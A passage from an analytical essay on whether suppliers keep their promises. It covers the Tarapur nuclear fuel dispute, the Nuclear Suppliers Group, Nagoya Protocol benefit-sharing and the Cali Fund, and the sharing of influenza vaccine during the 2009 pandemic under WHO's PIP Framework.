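Only one of the two shipments arrived. In October 1982, India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued in parliament that a law passed in 1978 could not affect an agreement made in 1963 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). American officials replied that they could not supply the fuel because Congress would not allow it. An opposition member said that Tarapur was by then running at 40 to 50% of capacity.

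Rao had not wanted to abandon the agreement, because parts of it still benefited India. In July 1982 the Americans proposed that France supply the fuel instead and that the rest of the 1963 agreement stay the same. The French then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, which India refused. France and India settled the matter that November, hours before President François Mitterrand arrived in Delhi hoping to sell fighter aircraft, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals*. France then supplied Tarapur until 1993.

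India thus received fuel for most of the promised period, despite several years of uncertainty and reduced output. This makes the Tarapur promise look better kept than it was, because the United States, the original supplier, stopped deliveries with more than a decade of that period left. The French deal also let the United States stop sending uranium while keeping the controls it valued, since India's undertakings stayed in force. A substitute supplier protects the recipient, but it also makes it easier for the original supplier to break its promise.

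### Countries that had not tested anything

After India's test, nuclear suppliers put pressure on countries that had done nothing similar. Before the test, President Richard Nixon had told his officials not to pressure any country to join the NPT. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses diplomatic records to show how this changed. Canada told Italy that it would get uranium only if it ratified the treaty, and told South Korea the same about reactors. The United States was less direct with Italy and Japan, but led them to believe that future supplies depended on ratification. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

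O'Mahoney does not treat these threats as the only cause, and Japan was also negotiating with the IAEA over inspections. O'Mahoney also discusses an earlier statistical study by Fuhrmann, which found that joining the NPT did not, on average, make a country more likely to receive nuclear technology. The findings are compatible if suppliers insisted on NPT membership mainly when they were alarmed and the buyer had few alternatives.

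In December 1976 Canada went further, announcing that future contracts would go only to countries that had ratified the NPT or accepted safeguards on their whole nuclear programme. In a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977), the foreign minister, Don Jamieson, said that Canada was prepared to lose business over this. Canada was not short of uranium and had nothing to gain by keeping it, but it wanted assurance that it would not contribute to another bomb.

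That same month Canada also halted all uranium deliveries to its existing customers in Europe until it had new safeguards agreements, according to Papers Past's *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*. West Germany soon ran into difficulties, although it had ratified the NPT the year after India's test. Canada needed terms that covered the whole European Community, because uranium could move freely between its members. France was an obstacle to such terms. Canada suspended shipments to Japan too.

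Much Canadian uranium went through American enrichment plants on its way to these customers, so Canada also wanted a say over what the United States did with it. An interim agreement between the two countries in November 1977 allowed shipments to resume. In 1978, Canada amended its agreements with Japan and with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Both amendments provide for a replacement system if the normal inspections lapse.

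Pakistan, like the Europeans and the Japanese, faced new conditions because of India's test. It refused them, and Canada ended cooperation with it in 1976. The IAEA was inspecting a power reactor that Canada had supplied to Pakistan, and more than 20 years later the agency was still confident that none of the reactor's fuel had gone into an explosive device.

A recipient could reasonably call this unfair. Suppliers could answer that the old assurances had just failed and that fuel and reactors would be very hard to recover once delivered. Both points seem fair to me, but they have different consequences for a promise.

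The suppliers tightened their terms for the reasons they gave in their answer, and many recipients stopped treating a signed supply agreement as secure because of what they had complained about.

### The suppliers' rule and the search for a guarantee

Canada could not make its policy work alone, because a country it turned away could buy elsewhere, as India had. After the test, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, had begun meeting in London to coordinate their export conditions, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. At the end of 1976 Jamieson regretted that they had still not agreed to require full-scope safeguards. In April 1977 Canada proposed making the group's guidelines binding, partly by changing "should" to "shall", according to the archive summary *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023). The guidelines remained voluntary, but the group later made full-scope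 safeguards a condition of supply.

Recipients wanted a rule that would bind suppliers too. In 1980 the IAEA's Board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to look for principles that both sides could accept, but the committee made no progress. According to the IAEA record, a delegate at the agency's 1987 General Conference complained that it had not succeeded after more than five years. The delegate also said that the more developing countries fulfilled their treaty obligations, the less they benefited from nuclear technology. Any useful guarantee would have had to settle whether a supplier could add conditions after signing, the question Tarapur had raised. Suppliers who had just tightened their terms had little reason to give up that freedom.

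The fuel reserve that IAEA members agreed to in 2010, now in Kazakhstan, leaves suppliers free to stop deliveries but offers the buyer another source, much as France did for Tarapur. It is most useful to a country that has lost its supplier for political or commercial reasons. It would help a country in India's position less if the agency insisted on the same safeguards as the supplier had.

### The exemption for India

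By the 2000s the United States wanted to resume nuclear trade with India, which required changing American law as well as the suppliers' guidelines. President George W. Bush's administration sought waivers from several sections of the Atomic Energy Act (Congressional Research Service 2006), including section 128, the full-scope safeguards requirement that had held up the Tarapur fuel.

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted an exemption for India by consensus, based on an American draft. Members could now supply India's civilian nuclear programme as long as it was under IAEA safeguards, even though India still had nuclear weapons and military facilities that inspectors could not visit. India undertook to continue its voluntary moratorium on testing and to follow the group's export guidelines. The text did not specify what would happen if India tested again (Rediff, *No direct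 reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008). Members reserved their national positions, so each could still refuse to sell.

The rule still applied to every other country, but the decision had weakened it somewhat. Italy, Japan and South Korea had joined the NPT partly to secure their supplies, while India stayed out, built weapons and still gained access to supplies. The peace organisation WILPF condemned the decision and accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected. Other critics feared that importing uranium would let India use its own for bombs.

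Supporters of the exemption could point out that isolating India had not achieved much. India had tested again in 1998, after 24 years without Canadian cooperation, and had never accepted full-scope safeguards. The exemption at least came with inspections of India's civilian plants. But these arguments do not address the message the exemption sent to other countries, that one with a large enough market and a powerful enough ally could wait until suppliers waived the rule.

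Trade followed quickly. The French company Areva signed a uranium contract, and Russia agreed to supply fuel for Tarapur, according to World Nuclear News' *India's first large uranium deal*. Canada later signed a new cooperation agreement with India. India shut CIRUS down permanently in 2010, as it had promised the United States.

In August 2011, India again held suppliers to the terms of an earlier bargain while they considered new conditions. With India's access to enrichment and reprocessing technology in doubt, its foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, told parliament that the 2008 exemption remained the basis for cooperation. He expected suppliers to honour their commitment to "full" civil nuclear cooperation, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011).

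## The Nagoya Protocol and the funds for sharing genetic benefits

Countries seeking a share of the benefits from genetic resources start from a stronger position than countries that wanted reactors, which had little that their suppliers needed. Genetic resources are plants, animals, fungi and microbes (including viruses) whose genes have actual or potential value. Tropical countries have much of the world's variety, while most of the companies that turn it into medicines, seeds and cosmetics are in rich countries. These companies are the holders of the benefits, because they control the finished products and the income from them. But the countries and communities hoping for a share control the raw material and can refuse to supply it, so a company that cheats one of them may struggle to get its next sample.

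### The bargain

For most of the twentieth century, collectors took specimens home without paying for them. In 1983 governments at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization described plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind that should be freely available. Critics of free access often cited the rosy periwinkle, a flower native to Madagascar that yielded two important cancer drugs and earned the country nothing. The periwinkle also shows why any rule that pays the country of origin has to define the term. The plant had spread through the tropics long before the drugs were discovered, and the Canadian researchers who isolated one of them used leaves from Jamaica.

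The Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments signed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, replaced free collecting of genetic resources with a bargain. Article 15 recognises each government's right to decide who has access to its genetic resources. In return, governments should try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. Countries whose companies and laboratories use the material must take measures aimed at sharing research results and commercial benefits, on terms both sides agree. The United States, home to many of the biggest users, signed the convention but never ratified it.

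A provider country could set conditions for collecting samples, but it had no practical way to track what happened to them once they were in a foreign laboratory. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted by the convention's members in 2010 and in force since 2014, tried to fix this by also giving duties to the user's home country.

### One transaction

Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to test a Kenyan shrub for compounds that protect skin. It first needs prior informed consent, which means the Kenyan authorities agree to the collecting after learning what the company plans to do. If a local community has rights over the plant, or the company is drawing on the community's traditional knowledge, the community has to be involved too.

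The company then negotiates a contract, which the protocol calls "mutually agreed terms". The contract defines the permitted research, whether the company may pass the sample on or patent what it finds, and the benefits it must share. The protocol lists many possible benefits, from up-front fees and royalties to joint research and training, but it fixes no rate. The two sides might agree, for example, on $20,000 in advance and 1% of sales.

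Kenya issues a permit and registers it with the protocol's online clearing-house, where it becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate shows who may use which material, and that consent and a contract exist. It can leave out anything confidential, including the price.

The next check takes place in France. Every member of the protocol must designate at least one checkpoint, an office that collects information about where users obtained their material. Under European Union rules, a user must declare that it has met its obligations when it receives outside funding for the research, and again when a product reaches the final stage of development. If sales of the cream then reach $5 million in a year, the company owes $50,000.

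Kenya has most of its bargaining power before the sample leaves the country. By the time the cream is on sale, perhaps a decade later, the company has everything it needs from Kenya, so the royalty is just a cost. The checkpoint can ask for the certificate, but its staff can't easily audit sales. If the company doesn't pay, Kenya has to sue for breach of contract, probably abroad. The protocol requires its members to make legal recourse available, but it created no court of its own. In the credibility condition, the penalty *P* depends on a lawsuit that a poor provider may not be able to afford, and the value of cooperation *V* depends on whether the company will want more Kenyan samples.

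### Three deals

The best-known early deal came in 1991, before the convention, when the American drug company Merck agreed to pay INBio, a private non-profit biodiversity institute in Costa Rica, for extracts from plants, insects and microbes. Two later deals in South Africa concern the traditional knowledge of the San and Khoi peoples.

| Deal | Agreed terms | What the recipients got |
|---|---|---|
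| Merck and INBio, 1991 | About $1.1m in cash and equipment over two years, plus an undisclosed royalty | The up-front payment and renewals until 1999, but no royalties |
| Hoodia and the San, 2003 | 8% of the milestone payments and 6% of the royalties that a state research council received | Small milestone payments, but no royalties |
| Rooibos, 2019 | An annual levy of 1.5% of the price paid to farmers | R12.2m (about $0.7m) in the first payout, in 2022 |

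Merck kept its promise and paid INBio, which trained local people as collectors and agreed to give a tenth of the up-front payment and half of any royalties to conservation. But Merck never marketed a drug from the samples, so there were no royalties. INBio later ran short of money, and in 2015 it handed its collections to the state.

Hoodia is a succulent that San hunters chewed to suppress hunger. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research patented its active ingredient in the 1990s without consulting the San, and licensed it to the British company Phytopharm. The San learned of this in 2001 and two years later negotiated 6% of the council's royalties. If those royalties had been 5% of sales, a product selling $100 million a year would have brought the council $5 million, of which the San would have received $300,000. Pfizer and then Unilever tried to develop products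 from the plant, but both gave up, Unilever in 2008 after doubts about its safety and effectiveness.

The rooibos agreement took about nine years to negotiate, but it produced money soon afterwards because rooibos tea was already selling in large quantities, so the San and Khoi did not have to wait for a discovery. They also did not have to work out which company had used their knowledge, since the levy covers the whole industry. South African law gave the industry a reason to settle, because companies need a benefit-sharing agreement to get a bioprospecting permit.

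The first two deals disappointed the recipients because they were promised a percentage of sales and the products never sold. No recipient in the three deals lost a large sum because a company refused to pay what it owed. A recipient can protect itself against a product failing to sell by asking for more money up front, though the company will then usually insist on a lower royalty.

### Permits, money and the cost to research

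By late 2025 the clearing-house held roughly 6,000 certificates of compliance. India had issued more than half of them, and only a few dozen of the protocol's more than 140 members had issued any. The number of certificates undercounts legal access, because some countries issue permits without registering them, and others, including Germany and Britain, do not require permission to collect. It is also a poor measure of benefits, because a certificate for a student's fieldwork counts the same as one for a drug company, and most certificates will never lead to a product.

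There is no reliable global total for the money, because most contracts are confidential and neither the provider nor the user has to report payments to the clearing-house. The published deals are probably not typical, since the parties to a successful agreement have more reason to publicise it.

These controls have made some research harder. In 2018 K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that national laws made under the convention were obstructing biodiversity research, particularly in the countries the laws were meant to benefit. Taxonomists, who identify and name species, often need to send specimens to a specialist abroad, and an official who fears biopiracy has little to gain by approving the shipment. The article makes a convincing case that the laws hinder research, but it doesn't measure how much research was lost.

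The Nagoya Protocol directs governments to simplify access for non-commercial research. But a sample collected for academic research can later be used commercially, and a government that approves access with little scrutiny may lose its only chance to set terms.

### How sequence data escapes the bargain

Digital sequence information is genetic data stored as text, which people can use without the physical sample. Suppose a university team collects a soil microbe with a valid permit, reads its DNA and posts the sequence in a public database, as many journals require. A company abroad finds a useful gene there, orders a synthetic copy and inserts it into yeast. Because the company never asks for a sample, there may be no permit or contract for a checkpoint to inspect. Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025) describes this as a loophole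 in the rules on physical collecting.

Providers had leverage because they could refuse access. They can still, at least in principle, stop a company from collecting a leaf in a forest, but anyone can download a sequence from an open database, including companies that have never paid anyone. *V* then falls to almost nothing, because a company that refuses to share its earnings can still download the next sequence.

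Countries could try to restore their leverage by requiring permits for sequence data, and some have extended their national laws to cover them. But the data are most useful in bulk. A researcher may compare one gene with thousands of others from dozens of countries, and negotiating with each country would make that impractical. Permits would also hurt scientists in the countries that require them, since those scientists use the same databases. And if a product draws on 5,000 sequences, there is no obvious way to divide a royalty among the countries they came from.

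An alternative is to leave the material or data open and have users pay into a common fund. Governments had already tried this with seeds.

### The Plant Treaty's fund

Modern crop varieties have mixed ancestry. One wheat variety can descend from lines bred in a dozen countries, so a separate deal with each country would be unworkable. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, usually called the Plant Treaty, came into force in 2004 and created a shared pool covering 64 crops and forage plants. Breeders get seeds from the pool under a standard contract, and payments under it go to a Benefit-sharing Fund for projects that help farmers in developing countries. The country that supplied the seeds gets no special share.

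A company has to pay if it sells a variety containing material from the pool and restricts others from using that variety for further research and breeding, as a patent might. It owes 1.1% of sales after deducting 30%:

payment = 0.011 × (1 − 0.30) × sales = 0.0077 × sales.

A variety with $10 million in annual sales therefore brings the fund $77,000 a year. Payment is voluntary if other breeders remain free to use the variety. Companies can instead pay 0.5% of all their sales of the crop, whether or not what they sell contains material from the pool, but they have shown little interest in this option.

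In 2009 the treaty's members set a target of $116 million for the fund by the end of 2014. Payments on sales contributed almost nothing to it. The first substantial one, a little over $100,000 from the vegetable seed company Nunhems, came in 2018. Governments provided most of the money the fund spent. Norway, for instance, promised an annual contribution equal to 0.1% of the value of the seeds sold in the country.

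Payments under this binding contract seem to have fallen short mainly because they were easy to avoid and slow to come due, not because companies broke it. Companies owed nothing if they used seeds from their own collections or left their varieties open to other breeders. Breeding a variety also takes about a decade, so material that a company received in 2007 might not have reached farmers until 2017.

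In 2013 the members began negotiating a replacement. Companies would subscribe and pay on a much broader range of sales, and the pool would cover more crops. The talks collapsed in 2019, partly over sequence data. Governments later reopened them and were still negotiating in 2025. Companies disliked paying on products that contained nothing from the pool, and developing countries were reluctant to put more crops into a system that had raised so little money.

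### The Cali Fund

The fund for sequence data has a broader base of contributors but no enforceable contract. Members of the biodiversity convention agreed on it at COP16, their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, and launched it in February 2025. Large companies in sectors that use sequence data, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, agribusiness and biotechnology, "should" contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company counts as large if it exceeds at least two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

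The two rates produce the same payment for a company whose profit is 10% of its revenue. A more profitable company would pay less on the revenue basis. For example, a drug company with revenue of $10 billion and profit of $2 billion would owe $10 million on revenue or $20 million on profit. Because the charge applies to the whole business, it avoids the problem with the older deals, which was having to trace a product back to a particular sequence.

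The fund's designers mentioned that it might raise $1 billion a year, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. Companies paying 0.1% of their revenue would need combined annual sales of $1 trillion to contribute that much.

Hardly any companies have paid. At the fund's launch, a spokesperson for the convention said the first contributions might come that spring, but Dwyer (2025) reported in *Revealed* that the fund was still empty in August. In November 2025 TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation, gave $1,000, although it was too small for the rules to cover. Its chief executive, Paul Oldham, whose research had helped determine which sectors the fund should cover, called the payment an "ice-breaker". Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, was the first to pledge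 a contribution, but Carbon Brief found that December that the company had not paid anything.

The fund ended the year with $997. It had earned $7 in interest and paid a $10 administrative fee, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). It had not transferred any money to a project.

By 20 October 2026 the fund had received $7,085 from three companies. Two were new contributors: Prozomix of Britain gave $5,000 and E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085. Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571. Twenty months after its launch, the fund had collected about 0.0007% of what its designers thought it might raise in one year.

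However, that figure does not measure how well companies kept their promises, because almost none of them had made any. Governments announced a scheme to share companies' money but did not require companies to pay. The governments had told communities that a major new source of funds was coming, and they failed to keep that promise.

### Why companies have not paid

A company that ignores the Cali Fund faces no penalty and keeps its access to the data. With *P* at zero and *V* close to zero, the credibility condition predicts that a company will withhold payment for even a small gain, and $10 million a year is a real saving for any company. Competition adds to the incentive to withhold. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The fund's founding decision invites governments to encourage payment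 through their own laws or policies, but Pakhi Das of the NGO Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had such legislation or was even discussing it.

Industry groups give other reasons. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026), published by the campaigning news site DeSmog, examines submissions to a consultation on the fund. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA) called the suggested rates "commercially unrealistic" and wanted companies to choose how much to contribute. It also wanted a guarantee that contributions would stay voluntary and would replace any payments that national or international law required for sequence data. The UK BioIndustry Association thought expectations of how much the fund could raise were unrealistically high.

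The worry about paying twice is reasonable, because a company could contribute to the fund and then receive a demand from a country whose own law covers sequence data. Contributors are supposed to receive a certificate, but it does little to protect them unless national authorities accept it. The objection to the rates is harder to assess, because 0.1% of revenue is small for a drug company that relies heavily on sequence data but may be excessive for one that barely uses it. IFPMA's innovation policy director, Guilherme Cintra, told AFP that the fund is based on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use the data to discover medicines.

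These complaints are better reasons to pay less, or to pay under protest, than to pay nothing. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, similarly told Carbon Brief that industry bodies would be more credible if they encouraged large users to start contributing while the arguments continued.

Some governments have tried to persuade companies to contribute, but this has not changed what a company would lose by staying out. A British government department approached at least two companies about taking part in the fund before its launch, without success. In June 2026 eight countries and the EU called for closer cooperation with business to secure contributions, according to Carbon Pulse's *LCAW26* (2026).

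### What the October 2026 conference did

The convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 for COP17. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* set out for ministers three questions about the fund that were still open in the last week: whether companies could count only the revenue from products that use sequence data, whether to issue certificates before the next conference had reviewed them, and whether to start paying money out under a provisional formula.

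Countries signed off on all the major texts on 31 October, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* kept the suggested rates without making them compulsory. It put off deciding whether to charge only on relevant products, and instead requested a study and set up a working group to report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. The draft supported issuing annual certificates in the meantime as an incentive to contribute. But it asked governments what they would need to do to give them legal effect, so it did not yet remove the risk of paying twice.

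Under the draft, half of the money would go to developing countries and countries with economies in transition. Of that half, 20% would be divided equally, 10% would favour poorer countries, and 70% would be allocated using an index of each country's importance for biodiversity. The other half would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, with 90% of it going to those outside developed countries.

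The president's provisional formula departs from the original idea of paying whoever supplied the resource. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a London School of Economics study of what the fund might raise and who would benefit, lists the geographic origin of genetic resources as one of three allocation criteria, but the formula doesn't use it. A country with rich forests would receive money even if no company had ever used a sequence from them. Leaving out origin is practical, since many database entries have no clear origin, but it further weakens the link between supplying material and getting a share.

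None of this would happen before the next conference unless the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received by that October. Companies with combined annual sales of $150 billion could reach that threshold in a year by contributing at the suggested rate. A few of the largest drug companies together sell that much, so the obstacle is companies' unwillingness to pay rather than the size of the industry.

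Conservation as a whole was better funded. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reported nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding announced around the conference. Most of this is better described as aid or investment than as benefit-sharing, because the funders do not owe it for using anyone's genetic resources. Even so, it may do more for some of the same communities than the Cali Fund does. But it is not especially dependable, since developed countries had missed a target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, according to Carbon Brief.

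### How much the cash totals miss

Defenders of benefit-sharing argue that early cash totals are a poor guide to its value. A new drug commonly takes more than ten years to reach patients, and most candidates fail. A programme of 50 research contracts could therefore look like a failure for a decade and then earn more from one success than all the others cost. Totals from the Nagoya Protocol's first years would not include that income, so they cannot show whether such a success will come.

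Cash totals also leave out training, equipment, joint research and access to results, which the protocol counts as benefits. INBio's collectors, for example, kept their skills after Merck left. Under the Plant Treaty, the seeds themselves are probably the largest benefit. Breeders and researchers, many of them in developing countries, have received millions of samples under the standard contract. When a farmer benefits from planting a drought-tolerant variety bred from these samples, the fund's accounts don't record it.

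This is a good defence of the Plant Treaty's pool, because the benefit is large and recipients can use it without waiting for a payment, but it is weaker for individual contracts. Companies often need local collectors and laboratories for their own work, so they would have provided some of the training they count as a shared benefit anyway. Non-monetary promises are also harder to check, because a provider can see at once that a royalty has not arrived but can't easily show that a "joint research programme" involved little joint research.

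The defence hardly applies to the Cali Fund. It charges companies on what they earn now, including from products they developed years ago, so they can pay without waiting for a discovery. Nor does the fund claim to provide training or technology instead of money. Landry argues instead that the small total alone does not show whether the scheme has failed, because governments might still create the conditions that would make companies pay. The rooibos levy suggests that companies would pay if their own governments required an agreement. The tea industry did so, even though it had also objected to paying for knowledge it had used free of charge for generations.

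## Influenza viruses, the 2009 pandemic and the PIP Framework

Viruses are genetic resources too, and Indonesia once bargained with them much as countries were meant to bargain with plants under the biodiversity convention. In late 2006 it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), and it withheld them for most of 2007. H5N1 seldom spreads between people, but it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections, and health officials feared a strain that spread easily. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008), Indonesia was reportedly reacting to an Australian company's vaccine derived from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO had also acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them.

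### Why the refusal gave Indonesia leverage

*Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) describes how laboratories working with WHO had analysed new influenza viruses, most of them from Asia, each year for about 50 years. The laboratories use the samples to track how the virus is changing, keep diagnostic tests up to date and prepare the strains from which manufacturers grow vaccine. Companies got the samples free and sold the vaccine to whoever could pay. Indonesia objected that it was supplying the raw material for a product it could not afford.

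WHO had no substitute for Indonesia's samples. Influenza mutates constantly, so a vaccine based on an old strain may not work well against a new one. Bird flu had hit Indonesia hard, and a pandemic that began there would reach rich countries too. Withholding samples was also risky for Indonesia, because its own outbreaks became harder to track.

Both sides appealed to international law. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory under the biodiversity convention, which covers genetic resources. Fidler thinks this stretches the convention, which was meant to help countries conserve valuable species, not viruses like H5N1 that everyone wanted to eliminate. The United States argued that WHO's revised International Health Regulations, a treaty that came into force in June 2007, obliged countries to share samples without preconditions. But the regulations require countries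 to share "public health information" and don't expressly mention samples. In any case, WHO could not make Indonesia send its viruses.

In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccine, but the standoff continued. In May WHO's members passed a resolution asking its director-general to create an international vaccine stockpile and propose fairer terms for sharing. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September. It had secured negotiations but no guaranteed supply of vaccine, and no other country had joined its refusal. When a different virus caused a pandemic in 2009, the talks were still stuck on whether benefit sharing should be binding.

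### Pledges and deliveries in 2009

That virus was H1N1, or swine flu. Doctors detected the first cases in Mexico and California in April 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) reports that rich countries placed large advance orders, which reserve a factory's output before it is made, and bought nearly all the vaccine that companies could make.

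Indonesia's tactic of withholding virus samples would not have worked in the H1N1 pandemic. Affected countries had already shared samples without asking for anything in return, and the virus was also circulating in California. A country can use its samples to bargain only while other countries cannot get the virus at home, so it has to secure any promise of vaccine before a pandemic begins.

On 17 September the United States pledged to donate 10% of its vaccine purchases to WHO, and eight other countries also promised to share. WHO (2009) welcomed the announcement as evidence of the countries' commitment to fairness. Fidler is less impressed, because the pledges came only after trials had shown that adults needed one dose rather than two, which doubled the effective supply, and after the virus had turned out to be mild. Both developments had reduced the gain from withholding vaccine in the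 credibility condition.

Manufacturers were getting only a third to a half of the usual yield from the original vaccine strain, and WHO cut its forecast of a year's output from 4.9 billion doses to 3 billion. On 28 October, less than six weeks after the United States had pledged to donate vaccine, the American health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said that it would not do so until all at-risk Americans had access to the vaccine.

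The table shows donations from the first pledges to the last deliveries. Its 2009 figures come from two CIDRAP News articles published that year, *WHO lowers H1N1 vaccine projection, targets some for poor nations* and *Three Asian countries top list to get donated H1N1 vaccine*. The 2010 figures come from the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 vaccine deployment update* (2010) and WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010), except the final total, which comes from *PIPDeploy*, a paper on a vaccine-planning exercise.

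| Date | Stage of the pandemic | Doses pledged | Doses delivered | Delivered as a share of pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2009 | Three months after WHO's declaration | About 200m | 0 | 0% |
| 17 December 2009 | Declining in North America, still high in parts of Europe | 178m | 0 | 0% |
| 3 May 2010 | A year after the first cases | About 200m | 20.9m, to 39 countries | 10% |
| 1 August 2010 | Nine days before WHO declared it over | About 200m | 60.5m, to 65 countries | 30% |
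| October 2010 | Two months after the end | About 200m | 78m, to 77 countries | 39% |

In September 2009 WHO expected developing countries to receive their first doses in late October or November, but deliveries began in January 2010. The pandemic killed an estimated 284,000 people in its first 12 months, during which WHO delivered about a tenth of the promised vaccine.

The final figure of 39% probably understates the donors' reliability, since demand had fallen by then. *The operational impact of deploying SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that African countries used only 62% of the 32.1 million doses they received. But most of those doses arrived after June 2010, so lateness may explain some of the low use.

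Companies promised more than governments did. CIDRAP News' *Non-vaccine aid for needy nations' pandemic response falls short* (2010) reports that WHO's list of donors at the end of June 2010 covered 127.4 million doses, including 60 million from GlaxoSmithKline and 20 million from Sanofi Pasteur. The United States was listed for 15 million, less than a tenth of the roughly 250 million doses it had ordered. Canada, which had pledged nothing while it was short of vaccine itself, was listed for 5 million.

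Donors caused only part of the delay. WHO would not ship vaccine until a country had signed an agreement and drawn up a plan for using it, and by mid-December only four of the first 35 countries in line had finished their plans. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), a review committee's report on the response, attributes the delay to differences in donors' willingness to give, worries about liability, complex legal negotiations, national licensing rules and a lack of transport and storage. With so many causes, it is hard to say how much earlier the vaccine would have arrived if the United States had kept its original pledge.

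### The drugs that arrived on time

Antiviral drugs reached poor countries much faster. In 2006 the Swiss company Roche had agreed to donate a stockpile of Tamiflu so that WHO could try to contain an outbreak at its source. The two agreed on the conditions for releasing it, stored part of it in Dubai and at WHO offices, and planned the shipping. WHO and its partners then rehearsed the plan.

H1N1 had spread too far to contain, so Roche agreed to let WHO distribute the drugs more widely. WHO decided to do so on 2 May 2009. The first shipments from the main stockpile reached Gambia, Ethiopia and Angola on 7 May, 80% had arrived by 15 May, and the last delivery reached Ukraine on 25 May.

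Roche had donated these drugs three years earlier, so nobody had to decide during the pandemic whether to give them away. Most of the legal and practical problems that later delayed the vaccine had already been resolved for the drugs. The vaccine could not be stockpiled in advance because manufacturers needed the new virus to make it. The drug stockpile was small, however. By March 2010 WHO had distributed 4.7 million courses of treatment, 6% of the 78 million it had originally thought poor countries would need.

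### How the PIP Framework works

In May 2010 Fidler saw no way to reach a global agreement on access to influenza vaccine. A year later WHO's members unanimously adopted one, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. The framework is a non-binding resolution, but it operates through contracts that bind the companies that sign them. This arrangement suited rich countries, which had opposed binding obligations to share benefits. It puts most of the burden on manufacturers and leaves governments free to keep placing advance orders for vaccine.

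A national laboratory that finds a bird flu virus that might start a pandemic sends a sample to another laboratory in WHO's network under the first standard material transfer agreement, SMTA1. Only influenza laboratories that WHO has recognised can be parties to SMTA1. Countries that share samples this way also consent to WHO passing them to recipients outside the network, if those recipients sign a second agreement, SMTA2.

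When a vaccine company asks for the virus, a public online register records the transfer, and the package carries a notice that the company must sign an SMTA2 in exchange for using the material. WHO lets the shipment go ahead while it negotiates with the company, because waiting for signatures had been slowing virus sharing. This is sensible for public health, but it means a company can have the virus before it has promised anything.

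WHO's model contract requires a manufacturer of vaccines or antivirals to choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced;
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
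- grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers, or to WHO.

The two vaccine percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%. Makers of diagnostic kits and similar products choose one commitment from a different list. Universities and other recipients need only consider contributing.

Many vaccine manufacturers have settled on donating 8% of their output to WHO and reserving 2% for it to buy at an affordable price, according to Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. A factory that finished 10 million doses in a week would then give WHO 800,000 of them and offer it another 200,000 for sale. This is a real-time share, a fixed percentage of output that the holder hands over as it is produced, whereas in 2009 WHO had to wait until donors felt they had enough vaccine.

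Sequence data is a weak point in the PIP Framework, as it is in the Nagoya Protocol. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that the framework's definition of the materials its contracts cover does not include genetic sequences. In 2019 governments narrowed a related gap by requiring a contract for some indirect uses of the physical material, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022).

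The framework's other source of benefits is the partnership contribution, an annual payment from manufacturers that use WHO's influenza network. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* puts the total due at $28 million a year. WHO uses an annual questionnaire to identify the companies that should contribute, and sets each one's share according to its type and capacity. The money pays for pandemic preparation and response, and for the staff who run the framework.

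### What companies have signed and paid

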